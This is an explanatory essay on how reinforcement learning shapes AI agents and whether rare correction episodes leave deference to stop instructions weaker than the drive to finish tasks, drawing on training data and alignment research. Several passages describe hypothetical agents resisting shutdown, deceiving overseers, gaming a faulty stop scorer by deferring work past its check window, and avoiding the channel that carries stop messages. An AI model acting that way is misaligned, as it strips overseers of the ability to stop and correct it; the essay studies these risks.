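# Reinforcement frequency and the strength of deference in AI agents trained by reinforcement learning

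## How reinforcement learning shapes an AI agent, and what deference means

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. Developers now use it to turn language models, which produce text one piece at a time, into AI agents, which carry out long tasks by writing code, running commands and calling other software. One argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, is that these agents will have a strong tendency to finish tasks and only a weak tendency to stop when someone tells them to, because their training scores nearly always depend on finishing and people rarely correct or stop them during training.

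### From text prediction to an agent

Developers make a language-model agent in stages. They begin with a neural network whose weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. In the first stage, pretraining, they train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. The resulting model continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations (prompts paired with good responses) and train the model to reproduce the responses. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own responses and a scorer rates them.

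Commercial developers seldom publish details of their training, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the larger model, with 32 billion weights, took about 47 days for pretraining and related stages on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and about nine days for everything afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning used some 2.25 million examples. The next stage trained the model to favour the better response in each of 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning then used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a model that already follows instructions fairly well, and it adjusts existing dispositions at least as much as it creates new ones.

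The scorer can be a program, another model or a person. In Olmo 3's training, a program compared mathematical answers with a reference answer, and a second language model scored chat responses from 0 to 1. People usually score attempts indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They compare pairs of responses, developers train a "reward model" to predict which response people will prefer, and the reward model scores the attempts.

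### One coding episode

An episode is one attempt at a training task, from the prompt or starting state to the end, after which the scorer rates it. For example, a prompt might ask for a function that merges overlapping calendar appointments. The model writes out its reasoning and then the code. Attempts by the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. A separate program then runs the code against test cases. Ettinger and colleagues tried two rules for scoring code. One based the reward on the share of tests passed, and the other gave 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise.

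If the model makes eight attempts at the calendar prompt under the all-or-nothing rule and two pass, the average reward is 0.25. An attempt's advantage is how much better it scored than the baseline expected for that situation. Here the baseline is the average, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25. The training algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the tokens of the two passing attempts more probable in their context and the tokens of the six failures less probable. Every token in a passing attempt gets the same advantage, including those in a useless comment or a detour that contributed nothing to the answer.

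The updated model then receives the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model had gone through 750 training steps at its first release and 2,300 by the next version. Its performance was still rising when the developers ran out of computing power.

An agent with tools goes through the same cycle, with more turns in each episode. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe the record such a model acts on. It starts with a system prompt that lists the available tools, followed by the user's messages, the model's responses and the output of each tool. If a person messages the agent mid-task to tell it to stop, the message can enter this record as more text. The agent's next step is an action like any other, and a scorer can reward it or not.

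### The policy gradient

The rule behind these updates is the policy gradient, a training rule that makes sampled actions more likely when they scored better than expected and less likely when they scored worse. "Policy" here means the model viewed as a set of probabilities, one for each possible action in each situation. The basic formula is

∇J(θ) = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

and its symbols have these meanings:

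- θ is the full set of weights, and J(θ) is the average reward that the model earns with those weights. ∇J(θ) is the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward rises fastest.
- s is the situation, which for a language model is all the text so far, and a is the action, the next token.
- π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction of change in the weights that makes this action more probable in this situation.
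- A(s, a) is the advantage. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and its size scales the step.
- E is an average over the situations and actions that come up when the model acts. Where an attempt has many steps, the terms for all of them are added together.

Replacing the advantage with the raw reward would not change the average direction of the update. Wang and colleagues explain that the probabilities of all possible actions in a situation always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and a baseline subtracted equally from every action's reward cancels out on average. Subtracting a baseline is useful because it greatly reduces the random noise in an estimate made from a limited number of attempts.

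The average covers what the model itself does, so developers keep generating new attempts as training goes on. Training is "on-policy" when the attempts come from the current model or one very close to it, "off-policy" when they come from a different or older model, and "offline" when they come from a fixed collection. Large training runs are rarely strictly on-policy. Olmo 3's developers generated attempts and updated weights at the same time, and sent new weights to copies of the model that were still generating attempts, to keep the gap between those copies and the current model small. If the model never produces a certain action during on-policy training, no term for that action enters the average, and the rule cannot strengthen it directly.

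*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at one prompt and computes each attempt's advantage relative to the group's average score, as in the calendar example. Developers therefore don't need a second model to predict the baseline. The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step that Olmo 3's developers dropped. In both versions, a group with identical scores gives no update.

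### Task drive and deference

A task drive is a learned disposition to complete the current task. Deference is a learned disposition to accept correction, a stop instruction or shutdown, even when the task is unfinished. A correction episode is a training episode in which a human or simulated overseer corrects, interrupts or stops the agent.

"Drive" is shorthand for a regularity in behaviour and does not imply feelings or urges. An agent with a strong task drive acts in ways that get the task done, across many situations and despite obstacles.

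An agent shaped by reward need not want reward. In the formula, reward appears only inside the advantage, where it scales a change to the weights. *Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme on how reinforcement produces learned values, proposes that reinforcement strengthens the computations that were active in the network shortly before it arrived, and that these run again when similar cues are present. It draws a comparison with the many people who know that heroin would strongly activate their brain's reward circuitry but avoid it because of other things they care about. The overview puts the programme's chances of success at less than even and acknowledges the rival view that a trained system always pursues reinforcement. The definition of "drive" used here does not depend on which view is right. How an agent behaves after reward has changed its weights has to be tested by experiment.

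### Four ways to step in

Discussions of deference often conflate four different events. The example of an agent moving a company's customer records to a new database can show how they differ.

In the mildest case, the overseer changes the instructions mid-task, for instance by telling the agent to leave out inactive accounts. The agent still has a task to finish, so even one with a strong task drive may comply readily, as long as it treats the amended task as the task. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) handles this kind of feedback separately from the shutdown button. It also notes a risk specific to such feedback, which is that the agent gains an incentive to manipulate people into amendments that remove barriers to a higher score.

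If the agent is told to stop when it has moved half the records, it cannot both finish the task and obey. Stopping the task does not shut down the agent, which can still explain how far it got or take up other work.

Shutdown ends the running process, so that copy of the agent can take no further action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists routine maintenance and upgrades, as well as imminent danger, as reasons to shut an agent down. The paper treats shutdown as one instance of a wider problem, which covers any mechanism that interrupts an agent and overrides its actions.

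Retraining changes an agent's weights, so it can change how the agent is disposed to respond to the next instruction. Because retraining normally happens between tasks, the agent can respond only to the prospect of it, and only if something in its training or in the text it is given indicates that retraining may happen.

An agent might accept one of these events and resist another. An agent that halts as soon as it gets a stop message has no unfinished command left to protect, but it could still act to preserve its current goals when it reads that developers plan to replace them. How an agent responds to stop messages is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to retraining.

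Researchers want agents to accept all four because developers discover many of their mistakes late. Training can instil the wrong goal, or an instruction can turn out to mean something its author did not intend, and people then need to step in after the agent has begun. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the word "corrigible" for an AI system that cooperates with whatever its makers see as a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist shutdown or changes to its preferences. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that an agent has this reason because such interventions usually rank poorly by its current reward function. The reason applies whether the system's goal is good or badly wrong, though people most need the system to give way when its goal is wrong.

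Corrigibility requires more than deference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. An agent that abandoned its work at the first hint of disapproval would be extremely deferential but nearly useless. An agent that provoked its overseer into stopping it would also fail, even if it obeyed every stop instruction. *Human Control* (2023) states the general condition that an agent follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them.

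### A training run with one stop in a thousand

A hypothetical training run makes the argument about rare corrections concrete. Its figures are illustrative and don't come from any developer's records.

Developers train a coding agent with GRPO on 125,000 prompts, with eight attempts at each, which makes one million episodes. In 999 of every 1,000 episodes, the agent receives a programming task, works on it with its tools and submits the result. The reward is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. The remaining episode in each thousand begins the same way, but partway through the task the overseer tells the agent to stop immediately and leave the files as they are. In these episodes, the reward is 1 if the agent makes no further changes after the message and 0 if it carries on, regardless of the tests.

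Only 125 of the prompts contain the stop instruction. The agent attempts each of them eight times, which gives 1,000 correction episodes. In the other 999,000 episodes, the reward depends on the finished code. Those episodes contain no stop message, so they never require the agent to choose between stopping and finishing the code.

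## The argument that rare corrections leave deference weaker than task drives

The hypothetical run has 999,000 episodes that reward finished code and 1,000 that reward stopping. The argument from rare corrections generalises from that imbalance, in four premises:

1. Training rewards task success in nearly every episode.
2. Episodes in which someone corrects the agent or shuts it down are rare.
3. A disposition grows stronger the more often training reinforces it.
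4. When two dispositions conflict, the stronger one decides what the agent does.

Therefore, a trained agent will tend to put the task before deference.

Anyone with a developer's training records could check premises 1 and 2 by counting episodes. Only experiments can test premises 3 and 4, which are claims about how learned dispositions grow and how they combine. The argument could fail on either of those two premises, however lopsided the counts are.

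Premise 3 allows 999 times as many episodes to make a drive much less than 999 times as strong. If strength rose with the base-10 logarithm of the number of episodes, the task drive would have a strength of about 6 and deference 3, so the task drive would still prevail under premise 4. But the difference in counts has to outweigh everything else that affects strength, including any difference in starting strength. A model that has been through supervised fine-tuning already follows most instructions, and "stop" is an instruction, so deference may start out stronger. The argument therefore assumes either that the two dispositions start at roughly equal strength or that later training is long enough to outweigh the difference.

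The argument also treats finishing and stopping as separate quantities, though one disposition could cover both. An agent disposed to finish the task unless told to stop would score as well as one that always finishes in the 999,000 ordinary episodes, and better in the other 1,000. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares such dispositions by working out which actions each would choose and how far those actions lead to it having influence in the deployed model. By that measure, the agent's disposition to finish unless told to stop does better than a disposition to always finish, however rare the stops are, although the advantage is small when they are rare. The argument therefore holds only if the habit of finishing spreads to episodes with a stop message faster than training teaches the agent to make an exception for them.

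### Who has argued something close to this

The numbered version is a reconstruction. It joins claims that several writers make separately, and some of them put the emphasis elsewhere.

Scott Alexander makes a roughly similar argument in *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*. He expects the first dangerous AI to go through the usual early stages of training and then "agency training", which reinforces completed tasks and penalises mistakes, mainly in coding and office work. He expects this to produce a scattered collection of goals, loosely centred on completing tasks and probably including curiosity, power-seeking and self-preservation, rather than a single drive to do office work well. He compares this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who want sex, food and status, and who sometimes devote their lives to collecting coins.

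Developers then add alignment training on top of these goals, and Alexander describes three possible results. At worst, the AI learns to recite the approved answers and keeps the goals it had. In the middle case, it learns particular lessons, such as not lying about whether it finished a Python program on time, but no general rule against lying. At best, it gains a second scattered set of goals, centred on alignment, alongside the first.

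Rarity matters in the middling case, where Alexander suggests that an AI might end up aligned on short tasks but not on long ones, because nobody has time to run alignment training over many year-long examples. The rest of the essay relies more on the order of training and on patchy generalisation than on how often each goal is reinforced, and it does not claim that the more frequently reinforced goal wins. The comparison with evolution even counts against premise 3. Natural selection favoured reproduction for millions of generations, yet, as Alexander points out, millions of people choose not to have children because it would interfere with their careers. He asks readers to take the whole picture lightly.

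*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) assumes that a fictional AI company puts about 95% of its research effort and experimental computing power into making its AIs better at tasks. The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario about the company that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote with Alexander and three others. In the forecast, the Spec, the written principles that the AIs should follow, matters for only a small portion of training tasks, often chatbot conversations or harmful requests. The 95% figure measures effort rather than training episodes.

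Kokotajlo's mechanism also differs from the one in premise 3. Instruction training first gives the model an identity as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and long reinforcement learning on agentic tasks then distorts it. The model might loosen its concept of honesty until it no longer interferes with tasks, or come to treat lying as acceptable when a task requires it. If the same happened to deference, task training would have weakened it, and its rarity in training would matter only because too few episodes restored it. Kokotajlo expects much more change in the first tenth of training than in the rest, which fits the logarithmic version of premise 3 better than the proportional one.

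One of Kokotajlo's examples gives a reason for optimism about deference. A model can learn never to threaten users without losing any reward for helpfulness, so that rule is likely to last. A duty to refuse unethical work may not last, because the model loses reward when it refuses. In the hypothetical run, a model willing to stop on request loses no reward for that willingness in the 999,000 episodes where nobody asks. By Kokotajlo's reasoning, the willingness should mostly survive, although he adds that considering whether to refuse could slow a model down a little at everything it does.

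*AI 2027* illustrates the imbalance with a fictional AI system, Agent-4, whose training is mostly about succeeding at varied and difficult tasks, with a small portion aimed at honesty. Agent-4 ends up liking success at tasks and treating everything else as an irritating constraint, much as a chief executive might treat regulation. But the scenario also gives a second cause, which is that the scorers can't tell honest answers from answers that only look honest, except on a narrow range of checkable claims. More honesty training with the same scorers would not have fixed that problem.

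Individual copies of Agent-4 in the scenario also don't care about being shut down, because it happens all the time in the company's ordinary research. The collective of copies does try to preserve itself, since that helps with everything else it wants. The scenario is a forecast in story form, so it is evidence only of what its writers expect, and they disagree. Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave estimates of 25%, 5% and 40% for the probability that the written specification would feature prominently in such an AI's actual goals.

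*We need to RL less* comes closest to the conclusion about task drives. It hypothesizes that developers apply so much reinforcement learning to programming and other capabilities that an obsession with "completing their task" replaces the models' richer values. The essay puts that phrase in quotation marks because it means getting a good score from the grader. The hypothesis therefore mixes a claim about the amount of training with a claim about faulty rewards.

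### Shard theory and the role of context

Shard theory, the research programme on how reinforcement produces values, comes closest to a theory behind premise 3. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of a post by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, uses friendship as its example. A friend's smile reinforces the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet or tell a joke. Events like this build a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts.

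The overview *Shard Theory* describes reinforcement as giving a computation more "staying power", which grows as the computation leads to further reinforcement. This agrees with premise 3, except that the gain applies when similar cues are present. In the overview's example, a baby's computation for reaching towards lollipops runs when a bright red disc is in view. In the hypothetical run, 999,000 episodes strengthen the habit of carrying on with the code when the record contains no stop message. How much they strengthen it when the record does contain one depends on how similarly the network treats the two situations.

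A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post that uses toy models to study how reward-seeking emerges, says that reinforcement learning on diverse environments may favour patterns of thought that apply in all of them. This claim depends on a similar condition, that updates made in one environment transfer to the others. The comment also attributes to the post the idea that some motivations may grow stronger because they can improve their reward faster than others. If so, how often a motivation is reinforced would be one of several influences on its strength.

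Premise 4 fits shard theory less well. In *Shard Theory*, well-developed shards settle their conflicts by something like negotiation, and the situation determines which shards are active. The overview describes a person whose other values keep a drinking habit in check by steering them away from reminders of alcohol, until one appears and the habit takes over. A stop message could similarly activate deference, which might then determine what the agent does even if it usually has little influence on its behaviour. Kokotajlo likewise allows for both agents that switch goals depending on context and agents that weigh goals against each other.

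Negotiation could also produce a worse result than a contest of strength. Someone who fears that a career in corporate law would make them more selfish might turn down the best law school for it while their other values are still strong enough to prevent that career. By analogy, an agent with a sophisticated task drive might learn to avoid the channel through which stop messages arrive. Its disposition to obey those messages could then be strong but never be triggered.

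### Other arguments for the same conclusion

Three other arguments also conclude that trained agents will resist correction or shutdown. Their proposed causes differ, so evidence for one of them does not automatically support the argument from rare corrections.

The most general argument is that most goals, by default, give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. It doesn't depend on facts about training or on the strength of a separate disposition to defer. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems along these lines for most reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) explain in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that such results don't immediately imply that a trained agent will behave this way, because training shapes which goals it learns.

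In the hypothetical run, both scoring rules reward what the developers want, and deference is supposed to end up weaker because of how often each rule applies. Another argument is that the reward itself is faulty. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models trained in four controlled environments with loopholes in their rewards learned shortcuts that exploited those loopholes. A faulty reward for stopping might give an agent credit for announcing that it had stopped, whether or not it had.

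Krakovna and Kramar argue from what training leaves undetermined. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been the best possible. In the video game CoinRun, the coin sat at the end of every training level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong to the set, and only a level with the coin somewhere else can separate them. Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where none of the states it can reach came up in training.

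Suppose that the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice there. Shutdown pays a reward r_stop once. Some other state, which the agent can reach and return to repeatedly, pays r_loop on each visit. Let V be the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less, and suppose that V is greater than 1. Shutdown can be best only if

r_stop ≥ V × r_loop,

so r_stop must be larger than r_loop. Now swap the two rewards. Shutdown pays the smaller amount once, while the repeatable state pays the larger amount again and again, so the agent carries on. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped goal fits the training record exactly as well as the original.

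If there are n repeatable states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is half when n is 1 and 90% when n is 9. This share can be read as a probability on the assumption that training picks at random from the goals that fit. The other assumptions are that the agent learns a goal at all, that the environment is finite, that no reward is negative and that the agent gives enough weight to the future.

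Random selection is the least plausible of these assumptions for a language model, which can already follow instructions when reinforcement learning begins. Kokotajlo observes that some concepts must be easier than others for networks to learn as goals, though predicting which ones remains "more an art than a science". The theorem also requires the new situation to be completely separate from training. If correction episodes have already exposed the agent to shutdown, and the new choice leads to similar states, the proof no longer applies.

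### What a hundredfold increase in corrections would do

The differences become clearer if the hypothetical agent's developers make correction episodes 100 times more common but keep the total at one million, so that the run has 100,000 correction episodes and 900,000 ordinary ones.

If the argument from rare corrections is right, deference should become much stronger. Whether behaviour changes depends on how strictly one reads premise 4. If the stronger disposition always decides, and frequency alone sets strength, the agent still finishes the task, because task episodes still outnumber corrections by nine to one. If greater strength only makes a disposition more likely to prevail, the agent should obey more stop messages than before. Anyone who expects extra correction episodes to help gradually is assuming this looser reading.

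If the problem is that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, the extra episodes help only to the extent that they change the agent's goal. An agent that kept its goal could learn to comply wherever developers reward compliance and still avoid shutdown where it expected no such reward. Good behaviour in the 100,000 episodes would then be weak evidence of how the agent would behave elsewhere.

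If the reward is faulty, the effect of adding more episodes depends on the fault. Suppose the scorer checks for file changes only during the minute after the stop message. An agent that schedules the rest of its work for an hour later would get full reward, and 100 times as many episodes would create 100 times as many chances to reinforce this behavior.

Krakovna and Kramar's argument implies that the variety of the episodes matters more than their number. The new run would contain 12,500 prompts with a stop instruction instead of 125. If all of them use the same message in the same sort of coding task, they narrow down the agent's goals in that setting but leave its response to an unfamiliar kind of shutdown as uncertain as before. A few episodes of the unfamiliar kind could reduce that uncertainty more.

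Researchers could use that difference to test the two arguments against each other. They could train two copies of an agent on the same number of correction episodes, using nearly identical episodes for one copy and widely varied episodes for the other, and then test both on a new kind of shutdown. The copies should defer about equally often if frequency is what matters, but the copy with varied training should defer more often if the problem is undetermined behaviour.

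### Animal learning as an analogy

Psychologists have studied for decades how the frequency of reward relates to the strength of behaviour in animals. Animals don't learn by GRPO, so these studies can make premise 3 more or less plausible for AI agents but can't establish it.

The matching law supports it. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein reported experiments in which pigeons could peck either of two keys, each of which delivered food at irregular intervals and at its own average rate. The birds divided their pecks in roughly the same proportion as the food they got from each key:

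B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards from them. A key that supplied three quarters of the food got about three quarters of the pecks. More frequent reward went with more pecking, as premise 3 would suggest. But the pigeons also pecked the poorer key, so the result favours the looser reading of premise 4 over the strict one.

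The pigeons also had both keys in front of them throughout. The coding agent can choose between obeying and ignoring a stop message only in the correction episodes, where stopping earns all of the reward. For those episodes alone, the matching law predicts that the agent will nearly always stop. For the law to predict that the agent will ignore stop messages, the 999,000 ordinary episodes would have to count as rewards for ignoring them. Whether they do is the same question about context that shard theory raises.

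The partial reinforcement effect counts against premise 3. When experimenters stop rewarding a response, animals that had earned a reward only some of the time usually keep responding longer than animals that had earned one every time. One common explanation is that an animal used to unrewarded attempts takes longer to detect that the rewards have ended. If we measure strength by persistence, the more frequent reward produced the weaker disposition.

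However, this effect gives little reason to expect deference to persist. It depends on the share of responses that earn a reward, not on how often the occasion for the response arises. In the hypothetical run, the agent earns a reward every time it obeys a stop message, while some of its coding attempts fail, so the analogy, taken literally, implies that the task drive would be more persistent than deference. The effect also concerns learning that continues after rewards end, whereas an agent whose weights stay fixed after training cannot lose either disposition through further learning. A closer parallel would be a second round of training that still rewarded finished code but contained no correction episodes.

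## How often training rewards task success and how often it rewards deference

Several developers of open models have published enough about their training data to check premises 1 and 2. Their figures support premise 2 if deference means accepting a stop or a correction, but not if it means following instructions in general. Premise 1 needs rewording, because developers choose tasks that the model often fails.

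### Published training mixtures

The table below groups reinforcement learning prompts by the kind of work they involve. Ettinger and colleagues give figures for two versions of Olmo 3, one that reasons at length (Think) and one that replies quickly (Instruct). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a model with more than 100 billion weights that the company Prime Intellect trained for reasoning and agentic work. A zero means the developers list no such category, though prompts in other categories may still touch on the subject.

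| Kind of prompt | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct | Mellum 2 Instruct | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 64,000 | 60,000 | 21,200 |
| Code | 23,110 | 20,000 | 57,500 | 8,600 |
| Science, logic and general knowledge | 0 | 0 | 57,500 | 40,900 |
| Agentic tasks | 0 | 0 | 36,000 | 2,200, plus software engineering |
| Instruction following | 30,186 | 38,000 | 49,500 | 0 |
| General chat | 21,387 | 49,950 | 0 | 0 |
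| Safety or refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopping or accepting correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NVIDIA trains its open Nemotron models on a similar range of work. The training environments listed in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) include mathematics, science, competitive coding, instruction following, software engineering, search, chat, tool use and long documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, reports that one model in the series went through 1.2 million attempts in 21 environment configurations.

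The number of episodes in a training run differs from the number of prompts in its mixture. Mellum 2 Instruct trained for 500 steps, each with 256 prompts and 16 attempts per prompt. That makes 2,048,000 attempts at no more than 128,000 different prompts, fewer than half of those in the mixture. At the hypothetical run's rate of one in a thousand, about 2,000 of those attempts would have been correction episodes. The published categories suggest the actual number was at or near zero, so the hypothetical run, if anything, overstates the share of training that involves deference.

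The companies behind the most widely used agents do not publish tables like this, so outsiders don't know what share of training at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google involves a stop or a correction, or how the scorer treats an episode that a person cuts short. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states that Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but it gives no figure for how much of the training does this. The open mixtures may therefore be a poor guide to the agents that most people use.

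### Attempted in every episode, rewarded in some

Developers remove tasks that the model already does reliably, so premise 1 would be false if it meant that nearly every episode earns a reward. Before training the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues had it attempt each prompt eight times and discarded the prompts it passed more than five times. The model had therefore failed at least three of its eight attempts at each remaining pass-or-fail prompt.

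Other developers also sort or filter problems by difficulty. Prime Intellect sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools by how often the model solved them, and stopped using any problem that it solved every time. For one coding model, NVIDIA dropped every problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts, which left only about 3,500. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA divided a set of financial research questions between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by their measured difficulty.

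The developers of Olmo 3, Mellum 2 and INTELLECT-3 also discard groups of attempts that all receive the same score. With 16 attempts and an all-or-nothing reward, every group that contributes to an update contains between one and 15 successes. A more accurate premise 1 would be that in nearly every episode the agent attempts a task and its reward depends on how well it does. The imbalance remains, because a failed coding attempt doesn't reward stopping. But not every episode is rewarded, and how much each rewarded episode changes the weights depends on the success rate. The filter would also discard a correction prompt if the agent obeyed the stop message in every attempt, so a training mixture could include correction prompts that seldom affect the weights.

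Some late training doesn't reward task success directly. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA first trained specialist models in areas such as software engineering, search and chat. It then had the general model make its own attempts and trained it to match the relevant specialist's probabilities at each token. The general model got no reward for finishing a task at that stage, but its training still favoured finishing indirectly, because many of the specialists had been trained with rewards for task success.

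### Three ways to count deference

The narrowest count includes only shutdowns, and the published mixtures list none. Training does cut some episodes short, but for technical reasons. NVIDIA gave its software engineering specialist at most 200 turns to fix a problem and did not train on attempts that ran out of turns or time. Prime Intellect ignored attempts in which the sandbox running the code failed, and JetBrains dropped attempts that exceeded the maximum length. No one told the agent to stop in these episodes, so it never had to decide whether to obey. Because the developers excluded the episodes, the agent learned nothing from them about being cut off.

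A wider count covers every stop and correction, including changes to the instructions, which are the mildest of the four ways to step in. The closest published example is NVIDIA's specialist in instruction following, which was trained on conversations where the instructions change partway through. Olmo 3's chat prompts include real conversations that shift topic, so some of them probably contain a user correcting the model, but the published categories don't list corrections separately. NVIDIA also gave its specialist in conversational tool use more tasks with long chains of dependent steps, to discourage it from ending its work too early. An agent trained this way can still obey a stop message, but the extra episodes add to the count for finishing.

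The broadest count of deference includes every case in which the model follows an instruction against its first inclination. This adds instruction-following prompts, which make up 29% of the training mixture for Olmo 3 Think, 22% for Olmo 3 Instruct and 19% for Mellum 2 Instruct. Each Olmo 3 prompt of this kind imposes up to five constraints, such as a required format, and the response earns a reward only if it meets all of them. The developers removed prompts that the model passed easily, so on most of the remaining ones its first attempt was quite likely to break a constraint, whether from inclination or lack of skill.

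Refusals and requests for clarification also belong in this widest count, but the open developers mostly teach them outside reinforcement learning. JetBrains put refusals and a tool for asking clarifying questions into Mellum 2's supervised fine-tuning. The stage that trained Olmo 3 Think to favour the better of two responses included 11,881 safety prompts, about 6% of the total. The "better" response came from a large model and the "worse" one from a small model, so training favoured the large model's response whether or not it was a refusal. NVIDIA, however, used reinforcement learning to reward its instruction-following specialist for declining to answer when uncertain.

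The share of Olmo 3 Think's prompts that train deference ranges from zero to more than a quarter, depending on the definition. Under the broadest definition, the mixture has about 2.5 other prompts for each one that trains deference, compared with 999 in the hypothetical run. Premise 2 would have little force at that ratio. Counting deference prompts separately from task prompts is also a problem, because an instruction-following prompt is a task too, and the same reward could strengthen both dispositions.

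### Whether the wider categories train the same disposition

The widest count includes every instruction-following prompt, because a format constraint, like a stop message, can require the model to abandon the response it would otherwise have given. If training makes the model generally readier to let instructions override its own plan, each of these prompts strengthens deference a little. Olmo 3 offers some support for this kind of generalization. The smaller reasoning model's score on a test of unfamiliar constraints rose from 28.3% before reinforcement learning to 41.6% after it, so practice with one set of constraints helped with others, but the test did not include an instruction to abandon a task.

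The opposing argument is that meeting a format constraint is part of completing the task. An agent gives up nothing by writing the right number of paragraphs, but it has to leave its work unfinished to obey a stop message. Asking for clarification also differs from accepting correction, because the agent chooses when to pause. An agent could learn to ask whenever it was unsure and still ignore a person who tried to stop it when it was confident.

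Refusing can even conflict with deferring to the user, since a model that refuses follows its developer's rule over the user's wishes. Mellum 2's results suggest that refusing and following instructions are separate dispositions. During reinforcement learning, the Instruct version's score on an instruction-following test rose from 69.3% to 75.8%, while its rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, rose from 8.4% to 23.1%. If they were the same disposition, the model should have refused more harmful requests as it got better at following instructions. JetBrains did not train a comparison model with safety prompts added, so the result can't show that their absence caused the change. One possible explanation is that the model became more willing to do whatever the user asked, which might make it more likely to obey a user's stop message.

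NVIDIA's training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, is a harder case. In each episode, the user asks for something harmless, and the agent opens a document, such as a résumé or a support ticket, that contains an instruction to take some other action. The scorer checks that the agent has not taken that action. This training is sensible, but it rewards the agent for disregarding an instruction that arrives in the middle of a task. The agent must distinguish such an instruction from a genuine correction mainly by where it came from. Learning to do this well would make the agent better at deferring to the right people. If it learned badly, it might treat a real stop message as an attack, particularly if the message arrived through a tool.

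Refusals therefore don't seem to belong in a count of deference, but changes of instruction mid-task clearly do. It is less certain whether ordinary instruction following belongs, and nearly all the available numbers are for that category. The answer depends on whether practice at following instructions that help complete a task transfers to following an instruction to abandon it, which counting can't establish.

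### Interruptions in deployment

People step in far more often when they use agents than the published mixtures would suggest. Anthropic measured how often users interrupted its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. It counted interruptions per turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. The figures cover interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

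Experienced users also let the agent work without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, so the increase with experience doesn't seem to reflect growing distrust. Anthropic interprets the pattern as people moving from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. Both kinds correct a task that then continues. The interruptions that look more like stops came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or when the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally (14%). If the same proportions applied to experienced users, about 3% of their turns would contain a correction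 or changed requirement, and slightly under 3% would contain something like a stop. These estimates are rough because the sample was not limited to experienced users and the published list of reasons is incomplete.

Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic warns that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features may have affected how often the agent asked.

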